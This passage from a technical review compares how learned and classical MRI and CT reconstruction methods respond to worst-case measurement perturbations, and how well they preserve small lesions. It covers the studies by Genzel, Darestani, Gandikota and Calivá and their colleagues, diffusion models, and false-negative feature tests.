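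Classical methods are also harder to attack. TV's output is the solution of an optimisation problem, so there is no formula to differentiate. A tester can instead treat the solver's repeated steps as the layers of a network and calculate gradients through them. This takes a lot of memory, and a poor gradient would make TV look safer than it is.

### Networks against TV on five tasks

Genzel and colleagues followed the rule closely. They trained more than 25 networks and used over two years of GPU time in total. Their five tasks ranged from artificial signals to knee scans:

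| Task | Unknown values | Measurements | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals with a few jumps | 256 | 100 random sums | 200,000 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 300 random sums | 60,000 |
| Ellipses, MRI | 65,536 | 10,941 on 40 radial lines | 25,000 |
| Ellipses, CT | 65,536 | 21,780 from 60 angles | 25,000 |
| fastMRI knees, single coil | 102,400 | 17,178 on 50 radial lines | about 17,000 |

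The networks included a plain U-Net and an unrolled network, ItNet, which alternates a U-Net with data-consistency steps. Genzel and colleagues gave TV the exact noise level for the signals and digits. For the images, they searched for the penalty weight that gave the smallest error at each noise level. Each network had to handle all noise levels with one set of weights, so the tuning favoured TV.

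The table gives the relative error in percent, averaged over 50 ellipse images and 30 knee images:

| Images and noise | TV | U-Net | ItNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipses (MRI), no noise | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Ellipses (MRI), 1% worst-case | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Ellipses (MRI), 8% worst-case | 20.7 | 20.4 | 19.0 |
| Ellipses (MRI), 8% Gaussian | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Knees, no noise | 8.4 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
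| Knees, 1% worst-case | 10.3 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Knees, 2.5% worst-case | 13.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 |

Ellipses have few edges, which suits TV, but its advantage over the networks disappeared as the noise increased. On the knee images, TV was worse from the start and deteriorated faster. If the errors due to noise are independent of each method's other errors, the 2.5% perturbation contributes an error of about 9.9% for TV, 5.5% for the U-Net and 5.9% for ItNet.

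Genzel and colleagues chose TV as their benchmark because it is provably robust. For images with few edges and suitable measurements, its error is guaranteed to be at most a constant times the noise. This bound still allows visible damage. At 8% worst-case noise, TV's error on the ellipses was about 2.6 times the noise. Buğday and colleagues see a contradiction between TV's proven robustness and reports that perturbations can harm it, but the two are compatible.

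TV and the networks produced different artifacts even when their errors were equal. TV lost resolution, turned smooth gradients into steps and produced isolated bright or dark points. The networks kept their images sharp but, at the highest noise levels, added ellipses that were not in the original. At 8% worst-case noise, TV had a larger error than ItNet but a better SSIM (0.93 versus 0.88). Genzel and colleagues explain that SSIM is less sensitive to isolated points.

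They then swapped the perturbations between TV and the networks. When they used TV to reconstruct the measurements perturbed for ItNet, the same false ellipses appeared, so these were already in the data, as in the CT example with FBP. The perturbations computed for TV had little effect on the networks' reconstructions.

#### Noise during training

The researchers trained all these networks with jittering, adding fresh random noise to the measurements throughout training. Networks trained without it did much worse. On the digits, the error of an ItNet trained without noise rose sharply at about 15% worst-case noise. In the CT task, 1% worst-case noise made a U-Net trained without noise clearly worse than one trained with it. These results also show that the search for worst-case noise could find severe instability where it existed, which makes the good results for the other networks more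 credible.

MRI training inputs are usually made by subsampling the complete scan, so they contain exactly the same scanner noise as the reference images. This unintentionally trains the network without any noise mismatch between input and reference. Genzel and colleagues therefore suggest adding simulated noise even to real measurements.

#### The sampling pattern and automatic diagnosis

Genzel and colleagues also replaced the radial lines with the parallel lines of the original fastMRI challenge. This pattern sampled 23% of k-space instead of 17%, but worst-case noise now caused line-shaped artefacts in reconstructions from both TV and a network. Some vertical features leave only a faint trace in the data because of the gaps between parallel lines, so a small perturbation can look like such a feature. A comparison of methods on one sampling pattern may therefore not hold for another.

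They also passed reconstructed digits to a network that classifies them, as a simple model of automatic diagnosis. Small worst-case perturbations of the measurements eventually reduced its accuracy to zero, whichever reconstruction method they used. The digits were still readable in the examples shown. A stable reconstruction method therefore doesn't protect software that analyzes the images.

The CT evidence is the weakest part of the study by Genzel and colleagues. They showed individual reconstructions from TV and a U-Net instead of full error curves, because gradients through the CT operator took a lot of computation.

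### Trained, untrained and sparsity-based MRI

Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) compared a wider range of methods in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*. They used ten multi-coil knee images at 4× acceleration and tested four methods:

- a U-Net
- an E2E-VarNet
- $\ell_1$ minimisation, a classical method that looks for an image with few significant wavelet components (small wave-like patterns)
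- ConvDecoder, an untrained network.

An untrained network reconstructs an image from one patient's scan without learning from other patients. The program starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network's output agrees with that scan. The network's structure favours natural-looking images, which takes the place of learned prior knowledge.

For the U-Net and E2E-VarNet, Darestani and colleagues used the ordinary gradient search. For $\ell_1$ minimisation, they avoided differentiating through the solver by searching for the image and the perturbation together. If $x^*$ is the true image, the search minimises

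$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|Ax-(Ax^*+e)\|^2+\lambda\|Hx\|_1-\beta\|x-x^*\|^2$$

over both $x$ and $e$, with a limit on the norm of $e$. $H$ calculates the wavelet components, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up their absolute values. The first two terms are the method's own objective for the perturbed measurements. The last term rewards an image far from the truth. The researchers then discarded $x$, kept $e$ and ran the normal reconstruction on the perturbed measurements to see the damage. They adapted the same procedure to ConvDecoder.

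Each perturbation was applied to all four methods, at sizes up to 8% of the k-space norm. The perturbations designed for the U-Net affected $\ell_1$ minimisation only mildly, as Antun and colleagues had found. But those designed for $\ell_1$ minimisation significantly degraded its reconstructions and had little effect on the U-Net. Replacing wavelets with two other common sets of patterns did not change this vulnerability.

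ConvDecoder appeared slightly more robust than the U-Net and $\ell_1$ minimisation, and E2E-VarNet appeared the least robust. Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the methods on this basis because one search for harmful perturbations may come closer to the worst case than another, especially as the untrained and classical methods required an entirely different search. The experiment establishes that harmful perturbations also exist for classical MRI methods, but it is not precise enough to show which method is safest.

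The networks also kept their advantage when test images differed from the training images in more ordinary ways. Darestani and colleagues moved from fastMRI to 18 knee volumes from Stanford, from knees to brains and back, and from typical images to the 100 that were hardest for another network to reconstruct. All four methods lost a similar amount of SSIM each time. The untrained and classical methods lost quality partly because researchers tune their settings on a particular set of images. The Stanford scans had a different k-space resolution from E2E-VarNet's training data, so the researchers had to adjust the resolution by hand before comparing E2E-VarNet with the other methods.

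On 22 knee images with marked lesions, E2E-VarNet had the smallest error in the lesion regions, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and $\ell_1$ minimisation. The methods ranked in the same order for overall image quality. These are ordinary errors on a small sample, so they do not show which lesions a network would lose in the worst case.

### Low-dose CT

Gandikota and colleagues judged networks less favourably. They tested two classical methods, FBP and TV, and four networks on 100 chest images from the LoDoPaB-CT benchmark. FBP-Unet cleans up an FBP image, and iRadonMap also learns the back-projection. LearnedGD and LearnedPD are unrolled networks. All four were trained on data with Poisson noise.

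The perturbations could change each measured value by up to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the range of values in the scan. The search took 20 steps and kept the worst result from five random starts. For TV, it calculated gradients through all 500 steps of the solver. The table's last column gives the largest factor by which any perturbation grew in the image, a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The factors depend on how the data are scaled, so only the comparison between methods is meaningful.

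| Method | PSNR, no perturbation | PSNR, 1% limit | PSNR, 5% limit | Largest growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBP | 30.4 | 25.2 | 13.0 | 15 |
| TV | 31.6 | 25.2 | 13.0 | 17 |
| LearnedGD | 34.6 | 21.1 | 8.6 | 30 |
| iRadonMap | 33.9 | 18.0 | 6.2 | 44 |
| FBP-Unet | 35.5 | 18.4 | 7.4 | 47 |
| LearnedPD | 35.7 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 143 |

All the networks were better than the classical methods on clean data and worse on perturbed data. LearnedPD was both the most accurate and the least stable. This fits the conflict between accuracy and stability, but accuracy isn't the only factor, because iRadonMap was both less accurate and less stable than LearnedGD. Gandikota and colleagues departed from the fair rule by keeping TV's penalty weight at 0.001 throughout. Tuning it to each noise level could only have improved TV's scores, so the fixed weight doesn't explain why the networks did worse on perturbed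 data.

Training with Poisson noise did not protect these networks against smaller adversarial perturbations. Without a perturbation, the images from TV and three of the networks differed from the measurements by almost the same amount, about 1.5% of the range, which is probably the noise level in the data. The typical perturbation at the 1% limit was smaller than that.

Gandikota and colleagues were surprised that the damaged images still agreed reasonably well with the measurements. Their figures suggest that the instability has different causes in different networks. At the 1% perturbation limit, the mismatch between FBP-Unet's image and the original measurements grew only from about 1.5% to 1.8% of the range. Its images with and without the perturbation would produce similar measurements, so the data's limited ability to distinguish them may be enough to explain the instability. For LearnedPD,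 the mismatch grew from 1.5% to 5.5%, so the change in the image would alter the measurements by at least 4%, over four times the size of the perturbation. LearnedPD failed to use information in the scan, even though its design includes repeated comparison with the measurements.

#### One perturbation for every patient

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that damages the reconstruction of many scans. Gandikota and colleagues computed one for each method from 100 images and tested it on 100 others. At the 1% limit, it reduced TV's PSNR from 31.9 to 23.3 on the new images, FBP-Unet's from 35.7 to 18.6 and LearnedPD's from 35.9 to 7.9. The damage was nearly as great as on the images used to compute the perturbations. A universal perturbation is a better model of a scanner fault than one made for a single patient, because a miscalibrated detector adds a similar error to every scan.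 The experiment doesn't show that any real fault has such a harmful pattern.

The universal perturbations did more damage than the perturbations tailored to each image. On the same 100 images at the 1% limit, TV's PSNR was 22.9 with the universal perturbation and 25.2 with the tailored ones, and every other method's PSNR was also lower with the universal perturbation. But the tailored search could have chosen the universal perturbation for any image. Unless the two experiments scaled their limits differently, the tailored search, with 20 steps, stopped well short of the worst case, and the universal search, with 500 passes through the images, came closer. The networks did worse than TV and FBP in both experiments.

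The perturbations transferred between methods, but unevenly. In the following table, each row shows the PSNR when three methods received a perturbation computed for the method on the left, at the 2.5% limit:

| Perturbation computed for | TV | FBP-Unet | LearnedPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 35.5 | 35.7 |
| TV | 18.3 | 16.9 | 16.8 |
| FBP-Unet | 21.4 | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| LearnedPD | 26.5 | 25.3 | 3.4 |

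The perturbations computed for TV and FBP seriously degraded the reconstructions of every network, while those computed for LearnedPD degraded the other methods least. The universal perturbations followed the same pattern. An attacker could therefore do harm in CT without access to the hospital's network, by computing a perturbation for FBP. In the MRI experiments of Genzel and colleagues, by contrast, the perturbations computed for TV hardly affected the networks.

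#### Changing a nodule

The advantage of classical methods largely disappeared when Gandikota and colleagues attacked single lung nodules. They used a second network that classifies nodules as benign or malignant, and searched for a perturbation that would reverse its classification of the reconstructed nodule. The digit experiment showed that a classifier's output can change without any visible change in the image, so they chose a classifier trained on adversarial examples to ensure that the search would have to alter the nodule's appearance. They used a smooth mask to keep the perturbation on the rays that cross the nodule.

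The search reversed the verdict in all 100 images for all six methods, even at the lowest limit. With TV, the PSNR inside the nodule region dropped from 31.8 to 22.7, while outside it stayed at about 32.3. The perturbations were typically about 0.2% of the range, or about an eighth of the probable noise in the data. The altered images therefore agreed with the original measurements about as well as the unaltered ones did, and a data consistency check could not have flagged them.

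Classical and learned methods were equally vulnerable in that the classifier's answer always changed, but the size of the visible change differed. At the lowest limit, FBP-Unet lost 16 decibels inside the region and TV lost nine. These losses are not worst cases, because the search stopped as soon as the classifier changed its answer. No radiologist judged the images, so the experiment doesn't establish how many of the changes would alter a diagnosis.

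Gandikota and colleagues suggest using the method to search for the most different nodules that still fit a patient's measurements and show them to a doctor. If a benign-looking nodule and a malignant-looking one fit equally well, the scan alone cannot determine whether the nodule is malignant.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models make a worst-case search harder in two ways.

The first difficulty is computing the gradient. The diffusion method that Han and colleagues tested evaluates its network 2,000 times per image. A search with 20 steps and five starts, like the one for low-dose CT, would require 200,000 evaluations and as many backward passes for one slice at one noise level. Each search step would also have to store or recompute the intermediate results of all 2,000 evaluations. Some diffusion methods take fewer steps. *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (2023)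 includes one with 150 steps, Score-MRI, in a comparison on adversarially perturbed 4× scans.

The second difficulty is that each run uses different random numbers. A perturbation that ruins the image for one set may do little for another. The search should therefore maximise the average damage over several sets $z_1, \dots, z_K$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|f(y+\delta,z_k)-x\|^2$$

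Researchers call this expectation over transformation. With $K = 10$, the search above would need two million evaluations.

Randomness also makes damage harder to measure. Suppose that repeated runs on the same scan scatter around their average by 5% of the image norm, and that a perturbation shifts every run by 3%. Two runs on the clean scan then typically differ by about 7.1%, and a clean and a perturbed run by about 7.7%, so the effect would be easy to miss. Using the same random numbers for both runs reveals the full 3%. For a patient, the more useful figure is how often a lesion disappears over many runs, with and without the perturbation.

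Work on image classifiers has run into both difficulties. Diffusion purification, a defence, adds noise to a suspicious image, and a diffusion model removes it before classification. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes exact gradients as infeasible to compute when each attack step involves 100 network evaluations. Its attacks use a coarser process with fewer steps, and on large images they were limited to at most ten evaluations.

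*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests purification against an attacker who knows some of the random numbers it uses. When the attacker knew the noise added at the start, a version with no further randomness lost almost all its resistance, while a version that also used random numbers when removing the noise kept much of its resistance. The paper concludes that the defence works mainly through randomness and does not effectively remove the perturbation. Reconstruction differs from purification because a scan's measurements guide every step, but the result is still a good reason to test diffusion methods with random numbers known to the attacker as well as unknown ones.

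#### The evidence from MRI

Han and colleagues avoided both difficulties by computing perturbations for two conventional networks and applying them to the diffusion model. They trained on 13,651 brain scans from 1,970 participants in a study of Alzheimer's disease and tested on 108 scans from other participants. A 1% perturbation computed for the U-Net-type network was enough to make the diffusion model produce false grey matter. Larger perturbations produced an artefact resembling Gaussian noise, which Han and colleagues consider harder to recognise than the artefacts of conventional networks.

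They suspect that the perturbed k-space data distort the diffusion process step by step. Their settings would make this easy, because at every step the program entirely replaced the model's values at the sampled k-space positions with the measured values, including the perturbation. A weaker correction would reduce the influence of the perturbation, but also that of the real data.

The study shows that diffusion models are not immune, but it does not establish how they rank against other methods. None of the perturbations was computed for the diffusion model, so its own worst case could be more severe. The comparison by Antun and colleagues has the same flaw, but here the diffusion model has the advantage. Han and colleagues do not report repeated runs with different random numbers, so it is unclear how much of the false grey matter would appear in every run. They suggest that TV might be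 more robust, but do not test this.

The diffusion tests of 2025 and 2026 examined disturbances other than worst-case noise. Wang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues used random noise in CT. *Outlier-Robust Diffusion Solvers for Inverse Problems* (2026) deals with outliers (individual measurements that are badly wrong) in tasks such as sharpening blurred pictures. No test yet appears to compute worst-case noise directly for a diffusion-based CT or MRI method.

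### Why the answers differ

| Study | Task | Methods | Perturbation | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antun and colleagues | MRI and CT | Six networks, with sparsity-based methods for comparison | Computed for the networks only | Networks unstable, classical methods little affected |
| Genzel and colleagues | Signals, digits, ellipses, single-coil knee MRI | Networks trained with noise; TV tuned to each noise level | Separate for each method, limited in $L_2$ norm | Networks at least as robust as TV |
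| Darestani and colleagues | Multi-coil knee MRI, 4× | U-Net, E2E-VarNet, ConvDecoder, $\ell_1$ minimisation | Separate for each method, up to 8% in $L_2$ norm | All vulnerable; no reliable ranking |
| Gandikota and colleagues, whole image | Low-dose chest CT | Four networks, FBP, TV with a fixed penalty | Separate for each method, 1% to 5% of the range per value | Networks less robust |
| Gandikota and colleagues, nodules | Low-dose chest CT | The same six | Separate, confined to rays through the nodule | All vulnerable |
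| Han and colleagues | Brain MRI, 8× | Diffusion model and two conventional networks | Transferred to the diffusion model | Diffusion model vulnerable; its own worst case unknown |

The choice of perturbation explains why Antun et al. and Darestani et al. disagree. Both found that a perturbation made for a network does little to a sparsity-based method, but only Darestani et al. also computed one for the sparsity-based method.

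Differences in training noise probably explain part of the gap between the results of Antun and colleagues and those of Genzel and colleagues. Genzel and colleagues point out that the networks in the earlier study don't seem to have been trained with noise, and their own networks became unstable without it. The two studies used different networks and data, so this explanation remains an inference.

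Neither explanation covers the conflict between the results of Genzel and colleagues and those of Gandikota and colleagues. Both groups attacked each method separately and trained with noise, but their perturbations differed in size. A change of 1% of the range in nearly every measured value amounts to more than 1% of the $L_2$ norm, because most values lie well below the maximum. If the typical value is half the maximum, it amounts to 2%, which is the highest level in the CT experiment of Genzel and colleagues. The smallest perturbations in the low-dose CT tests are therefore roughly as large as the largest in the earlier CT test.

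CT and MRI also differ in how measurement errors affect the image a network receives. In single-coil MRI, zero-filling turns a measurement error into an image error of the same norm. In CT, the FBP filter amplifies high-frequency noise, so a network that starts from an FBP image receives an error that has already grown. The good results for networks come mainly from MRI-like tasks and the bad ones from CT. Comparing the low-dose CT networks with a TV method tuned to each $L_2$ noise level, from 0.2% to 2%, would show whether perturbation size or scan type matters more.

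## Finding small structures that a network erases

A test for missed lesions has to use a perturbation that a correct method would show. A method that returned the same picture of a healthy knee for every patient would miss every lesion, but it would pass any test with harmful noise because no perturbation could change its output. Cheng, Calivá and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, designed a test for missed lesions in accelerated MRI, and Calivá and colleagues developed it further in 2021. The test adds a small visible structure to a complete image, simulates the accelerated scan and checks whether the network's reconstruction still shows it. A false negative adversarial feature (FNAF) is a synthetic structure chosen because the network fails to reconstruct it.

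The fastMRI challenges, public competitions in MRI reconstruction, gave researchers a reason to look for small structures that networks erase. In the 2019 challenge, the best networks lost some small abnormalities, including a meniscal tear and bony outgrowths beneath the cartilage. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* reports that in one image every competing network missed a tear that might have needed surgery. In the 2020 challenge, several radiologists judged that none of the 8× reconstructions would be clinically acceptable.

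### The objective

Calivá and colleagues use letters differently from the measurement model. In their notation, $y$ is the complete image and $x$ the zero-filled image that the network receives. The function $U$ turns one into the other by deleting k-space samples:

$$U(y) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(M\,\mathcal{F}(y))$$

The search looks for a structure $\delta'$ that maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y+\delta') \quad\text{with}\quad \delta = U(\delta')$$

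where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the error of its output. The structure appears twice. The network's input contains $\delta$, the undersampled version, and the reference image contains $\delta'$, the complete version. With hidden noise, the reference stays the same and the network should ignore the change. Here the reference changes too, so ignoring the structure counts as an error.

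Undersampling is linear, so $U(y+\delta') = U(y)+U(\delta')$. The input $x+\delta$ is therefore exactly what the simulated scan would give for a patient who really had the structure. Calivá and colleagues used single-coil data and left the multi-coil version for future work. In the measurement model, that version would add $A\delta'$ to the measurements, which requires the coil sensitivity maps.

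### Searching over shapes and positions

Each test structure consisted of 10 connected pixels inside the central 120 × 120 pixels of the image, a region covering about 14% of the image's area. For each of the 7,135 validation slices, the program drew 11 random shapes at random positions, reconstructed the slice with each one and recorded the highest error.

The error is the NMSE within a mask $T$, which covers the structure and a border of 5 pixels around it. If $f$ is the network, the program calculates

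$$\frac{\|T\odot(f(x+\delta)-(y+\delta'))\|^2}{\|T\odot(y+\delta')\|^2}$$

The border is included because a structure can also vanish by blending into its surroundings, which the error on the 10 pixels alone might not reflect. The structure counts as a hit, meaning the network has lost it, if the error exceeds 0.25.

Gradient ascent does not work directly on the position. A structure sits at a whole-numbered row and column, so the error jumps when the structure moves by a pixel and is undefined in between. Backpropagation can calculate how the error depends on the brightness of each pixel, but not how it depends on where the structure is. Calivá and colleagues describe a workaround using finite differences. For a coordinate $p$ and a step $h$, the program estimates the slope as

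$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(p+h/2)-\mathcal{L}(p-h/2)}{h}$$

and moves the structure in the direction of increasing error. Each move takes four reconstructions, two for the row and two for the column, so a budget of 11 reconstructions allows only two moves.

Random search was the more effective attack in the 2020 study, and Calivá and colleagues kept it. It probably worked better because the error varies irregularly from place to place, so following the gradient often leads to a minor peak, whereas 11 random draws sample 11 different parts of the joint. Random search also needs no gradients, so a tester can use it on total variation (TV) reconstruction, a diffusion model or a manufacturer's software, provided that the program accepts altered k-space data.

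Its weakness is that it tests only a tiny fraction of the possible structures. Ten pixels can form 36,446 connected shapes if pixels have to share an edge, and counting every possible position gives roughly 500 million structures per slice. Eleven draws will usually find a failure that affects one structure in five, but will find one that affects one in a thousand in only about 1% of slices. A tester who wants gradients could use a smooth spot whose centre may lie between pixels, since shifting it changes the brightness values gradually.

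### Hit rates of ordinary networks

Calivá and colleagues tested the fastMRI U-Net and I-RIM, a recurrent network that refines its image in repeated steps and won the single-coil knee challenge. The last column of the table, calculated from their hit rates, gives the probability $p$ that a single random structure would be lost. It assumes that every slice is equally difficult, so that a hit rate $H$ equals $1-(1-p)^{11}$.

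| Network | Acceleration | Slices with a hit | Average highest error | Implied loss rate per structure, $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 4× | 88.89% | 0.580 | 18% |
| U-Net | 8× | 92.96% | 0.793 | 21% |
| I-RIM | 4× | 10.62% | 0.195 | 1% |
| I-RIM | 8× | 91.00% | 0.331 | 20% |

The U-Net's hit rate of 89% means that it lost at least one of the 11 small structures in 89% of slices, not that it loses 89% of small structures. If slices differ in difficulty, the true loss rate per structure is higher than the last column shows, but it can't be calculated from the hit rate alone. Two hit rates are comparable only if both searches used the same number of draws. For example, if slices are equally difficult, I-RIM's hit rate of 10.62% with 11 draws corresponds to a loss rate of about 1% per structure, and 100 draws would raise the hit rate to about 64%.

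Image quality scores were a poor guide to these differences. At 4×, I-RIM's PSNR was only 0.6 decibels higher than the U-Net's (32.45 against 31.85), yet its hit rate was one-eighth of the U-Net's. At 8×, its PSNR lead grew to 1.1 decibels, but its advantage in hit rate almost disappeared.

#### What the threshold does

Calivá and colleagues chose the limit of 0.25 by inspecting images, where structures with a higher error had disappeared. They deliberately set it high and suspect that the true hit rates are higher, because some structures below the limit may also have been lost.

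A simple case supports them. A structure of 2 × 5 pixels and its border cover about 140 pixels, and the brightness of the border adds to the denominator of the error. Suppose the surroundings are uniform and the network reconstructs them perfectly. Erasing the structure then gives an error above 0.25 only if the structure was more than 3.5 times as bright as its surroundings. If it was twice as bright, erasing it gives an error of 0.06. On a black background, by contrast, showing the structure at half its brightness gives an error of 0.25.

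The search therefore tends to select dark surroundings, where losing the same structure produces a larger error. Erasure alone would produce the U-Net's average error of 0.58 only if the structure were about seven times as bright as its surroundings. Either the structures were that bright, or the network made other errors inside the mask. Calculating the error in the same mask without the structure would show which, just as reconstructing the lesion-free slice does in the CT lesion test.

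I-RIM's results are especially sensitive to the threshold of 0.25, because its average error was below the threshold at 4× (0.195) and above it at 8× (0.331). The average error rose 1.7-fold from 4× to 8×, but the hit rate rose almost ninefold. At 8×, 91% of the errors exceeded 0.25. Given the average of 0.331, at most 41% could have exceeded 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would have cut the hit rate by more than half. Publishing the whole distribution of errors would avoid this dependence on one threshold.

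The 2020 results use yet another scale. In their conference slides, Cheng and colleagues report a loss of 0.0011 for a successful example and 0.00023 for a failed one, so the 2021 threshold can't have applied. They acknowledge that they had defined a hit heuristically.

### Did the scan or the network lose the structure?

Cheng and colleagues considered two explanations for the lost structures. The first was that undersampling had destroyed all information about a structure, so a network could show it only by inferring it from other changes in the anatomy. The second was that the scan still contained a weakened trace of the structure, but the network did not use it because such structures are rare in the training data. Better training could solve the second problem but generally not the first.

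To decide between them, the program compared the network's inputs with and without the structure and required

$$D(x+\delta,\,x) > \epsilon$$

where $D$ is the mean square difference and $\epsilon$ an allowance for noise. More than 99% of structures passed in every setting. Calivá and colleagues conclude that undersampling had not completely removed most of the structures. That much is right, but it is a weak requirement. By linearity, the difference between the two inputs is simply $\delta$, so the check measures how much of the structure falls on the sampled k-space lines. For a small structure, some always does. The table gives the approximate share of the structure's squared norm that the standard fastMRI masks record, for a scan of 320 lines with randomly chosen outer lines. Widths are in the direction in which the scan skips lines.

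| Structure | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 25% | 12.5% |
| Sharp, 3 pixels (1.5 mm) wide | 38% | 20% |
| Smooth, 4.7 mm wide at half its height | 87% | 57% |

A trace of this size does not prove that any method could recover the structure. The check subtracts two versions of the same scan with identical noise, so the noise cancels, but a real patient has only one scan. Suppose a structure covers 10 pixels with a contrast of 1.5 times the noise in a complete image, and an ideal detector is given its exact shape and the rest of the anatomy. With complete data, the structure's signal is 4.7 times the noise. For a sharp structure 3 pixels wide, this falls to 2.9 times at 4× and 2.1 times at 8×. About 1,440 such structures would fit side by side in the central crop. At 8×, noise alone would produce a signal at least as strong at about 25 of those places, compared with almost none in a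 complete scan. The detector could not distinguish the real structure from these false signals, although the data contain a fifth of the structure's squared norm.

Other anatomy can also leave a similar trace. The check measures the distance only to the same slice without the structure, but a network has to rule out every plausible slice. For example, a scan of every second k-space line cannot distinguish a lesion from the same lesion half a field of view away, yet both would pass the check with a strong trace.

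In 2025, *Mind the Detail*, by Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues, showed how much reconstructions can differ while matching the same real MRI data. Its method starts from an existing reconstruction and alters the regions where a detection network suspects pathology, or that a user has marked, to make them as different as possible in the features the network uses to recognise disease. After each step it restores the measured k-space values, so every version agrees with the data. A limit on the total change discourages invented lesions. With three versions of each knee image, a separate detector found more of the pathologies marked in fastMRI+ than in three reconstructions from E2E-VarNet or from either of two diffusion methods. Its average precision stayed about the same or improved, so the gain did not come simply from extra false alarms.

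When images with and without a lesion both fit the measurements, a network that erases the lesion has chosen the wrong image from those the data allow. Neither of the two explanations quite covers this case. Morshuis and colleagues suggest acquiring more data when the alternative images disagree. Their results in manual mode are probably better than a doctor would achieve, since the simulated user drew boxes close to the true lesions.

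#### The weak correlation

Calivá and colleagues also compared the size of each structure's trace with the network's error. Structures with a larger trace had slightly smaller errors, but the correlation was only $r = -0.14$, so trace size accounted for about 2% of the variation in error. They infer that lost information contributes to the failures but does not fully explain them.

The correlation is less informative than it looks. All the structures had 10 pixels, so their traces may have differed little, and a quantity that hardly varies can't explain much variation in anything else. The trace varies more between acceleration factors. Going from 4× to 8× roughly halves the recorded share of a small sharp structure, and I-RIM lost far more structures at 8×. But aliasing also gets worse and the network needs different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trace. A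 cleaner experiment would keep the mask fixed and vary the contrast of the structures to show how strong a trace each network needs.

Cheng and colleagues also tested I-RIM on structures that the U-Net had lost, and it lost 89.48% of them. Both networks may have failed because the measured data were inadequate for recovering these structures, or because both had trained on the same knees, in which such structures hardly occur.

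After I-RIM was retrained with synthetic structures, its hit rate at 4× acceleration fell to 0.014%. The structures were placed at random, so the network must have located them from the measurements. This is better evidence that the networks had failed to use available information, but it applies only to structures as bright as those in the test.

### How far the synthetic shapes resemble lesions

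Real lesions vary in size, contrast and texture, and occur in particular tissues. A random 10-pixel shape has a sharp outline and may cross the boundary between two tissues. It is probably easier to lose than a broad, smooth lesion of the same contrast, which would have most of its signal energy in the fully sampled centre of k-space. It may be easier to preserve than a faint cartilage defect, which is hard to see even in a complete scan. Calivá and colleagues accept that FNAFs may not represent real abnormalities. They argue that the failures still matter because a reconstruction method should recover any small feature, and they propose adding larger shapes and more medical knowledge to the generator.

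Darestani and colleagues compared reconstruction methods using a fixed structure rather than the FNAF search, because the search's settings differ between methods and, like their search for harmful noise, it may not find the worst case for every method. The structure was a 3 × 3 pixel square as bright as the brightest pixel in the image, and they moved it to every location in one knee slice. For each position, they reconstructed the slice from 4× multi-coil data and measured the error on the nine pixels.

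E2E-VarNet and $\ell_1$ minimisation did worse in dark regions. All four methods had their own weak areas, including the two that had no training, so the effect of location is not specific to learned methods. The larger errors in dark regions may come partly from the way error was measured. A bright square has more contrast on a dark background, so a method that always lost 30% of the contrast would have its largest errors there. Dividing each error by the squared contrast would remove this effect. Darestani and colleagues scaled each error map separately from 0 to 1, so the maps show each method's weak areas but can't be used to rank the methods.

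### Later tests with lesions

Xiao, Li and colleagues, in *Are deep learning MR reconstruction models robust against adversarial attacks?*, tested three networks on images with new lesions. Networks with a built-in model of the scan were relatively more robust than those that learn the whole reconstruction from data. I-RIM's advantage over the U-Net at 4× acceleration is consistent with this, though the advantage almost disappeared at 8×.

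Testing with real lesions avoids the doubt about synthetic shapes, but it requires a way to decide whether a lesion has survived reconstruction. In *End-to-End AI-based MRI Reconstruction and Lesion Detection Pipeline*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a program that detects meniscal tears. It found tears less reliably after common reconstruction methods, a loss that scores such as SSIM had not captured. *Multi-branch Cascaded Swin Transformers with Attention to k-space Sampling Pattern* (2022) tested a new network on the knee scans in which Calivá and colleagues had marked lesions, but evaluated it with PSNR and SSIM, and reported high scores on both. These scores barely change when a small lesion is lost, a problem that *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) calls the "metric blind spot".

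The clearest evidence on lesion size comes from super-resolution, a related task in which a program computes a finer image from a coarse one. *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?* (2026) examined brain scans of 29 people with 2,597 hand-marked lesions. It counted a lesion as erased if a segmentation program found it in the original high-resolution image but not in the image reconstructed from 5 mm data. This rule excludes lesions that the segmentation program misses even in the original image, and it would work equally well for accelerated MRI.

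Erasure was far more common than false lesions, which were rare at every size. It mostly affected the smallest lesions and fell steeply as diameter increased. The learned methods erased fewer small lesions than plain interpolation did, but one, INR, added more false lesions and raised the total lesion volume to 54% above the manual figure. Counting only erased lesions would have missed this problem. The rates may not apply to accelerated MRI, because skipped k-space lines cause aliasing, whereas coarse data blend a small lesion with its neighbours.

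Synthetic lesions are still useful because the tester knows exactly what should appear and can produce as many as needed. *LesionStudio* (2026), a platform for emission tomography, which images a radioactive tracer in the body, includes a test of whether they look realistic. MRI researchers could copy this test, though random 10-pixel shapes would probably fail it. A physician read scans containing 30 inserted lesions as well as real ones, and found 26 of the inserted lesions and 29 real ones. The physician's confidence ratings separated the two kinds no better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.49, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. With so few lesions and only one reader, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.64, so the physician may still have had a modest ability to tell them apart.

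## Training a network to keep small structures

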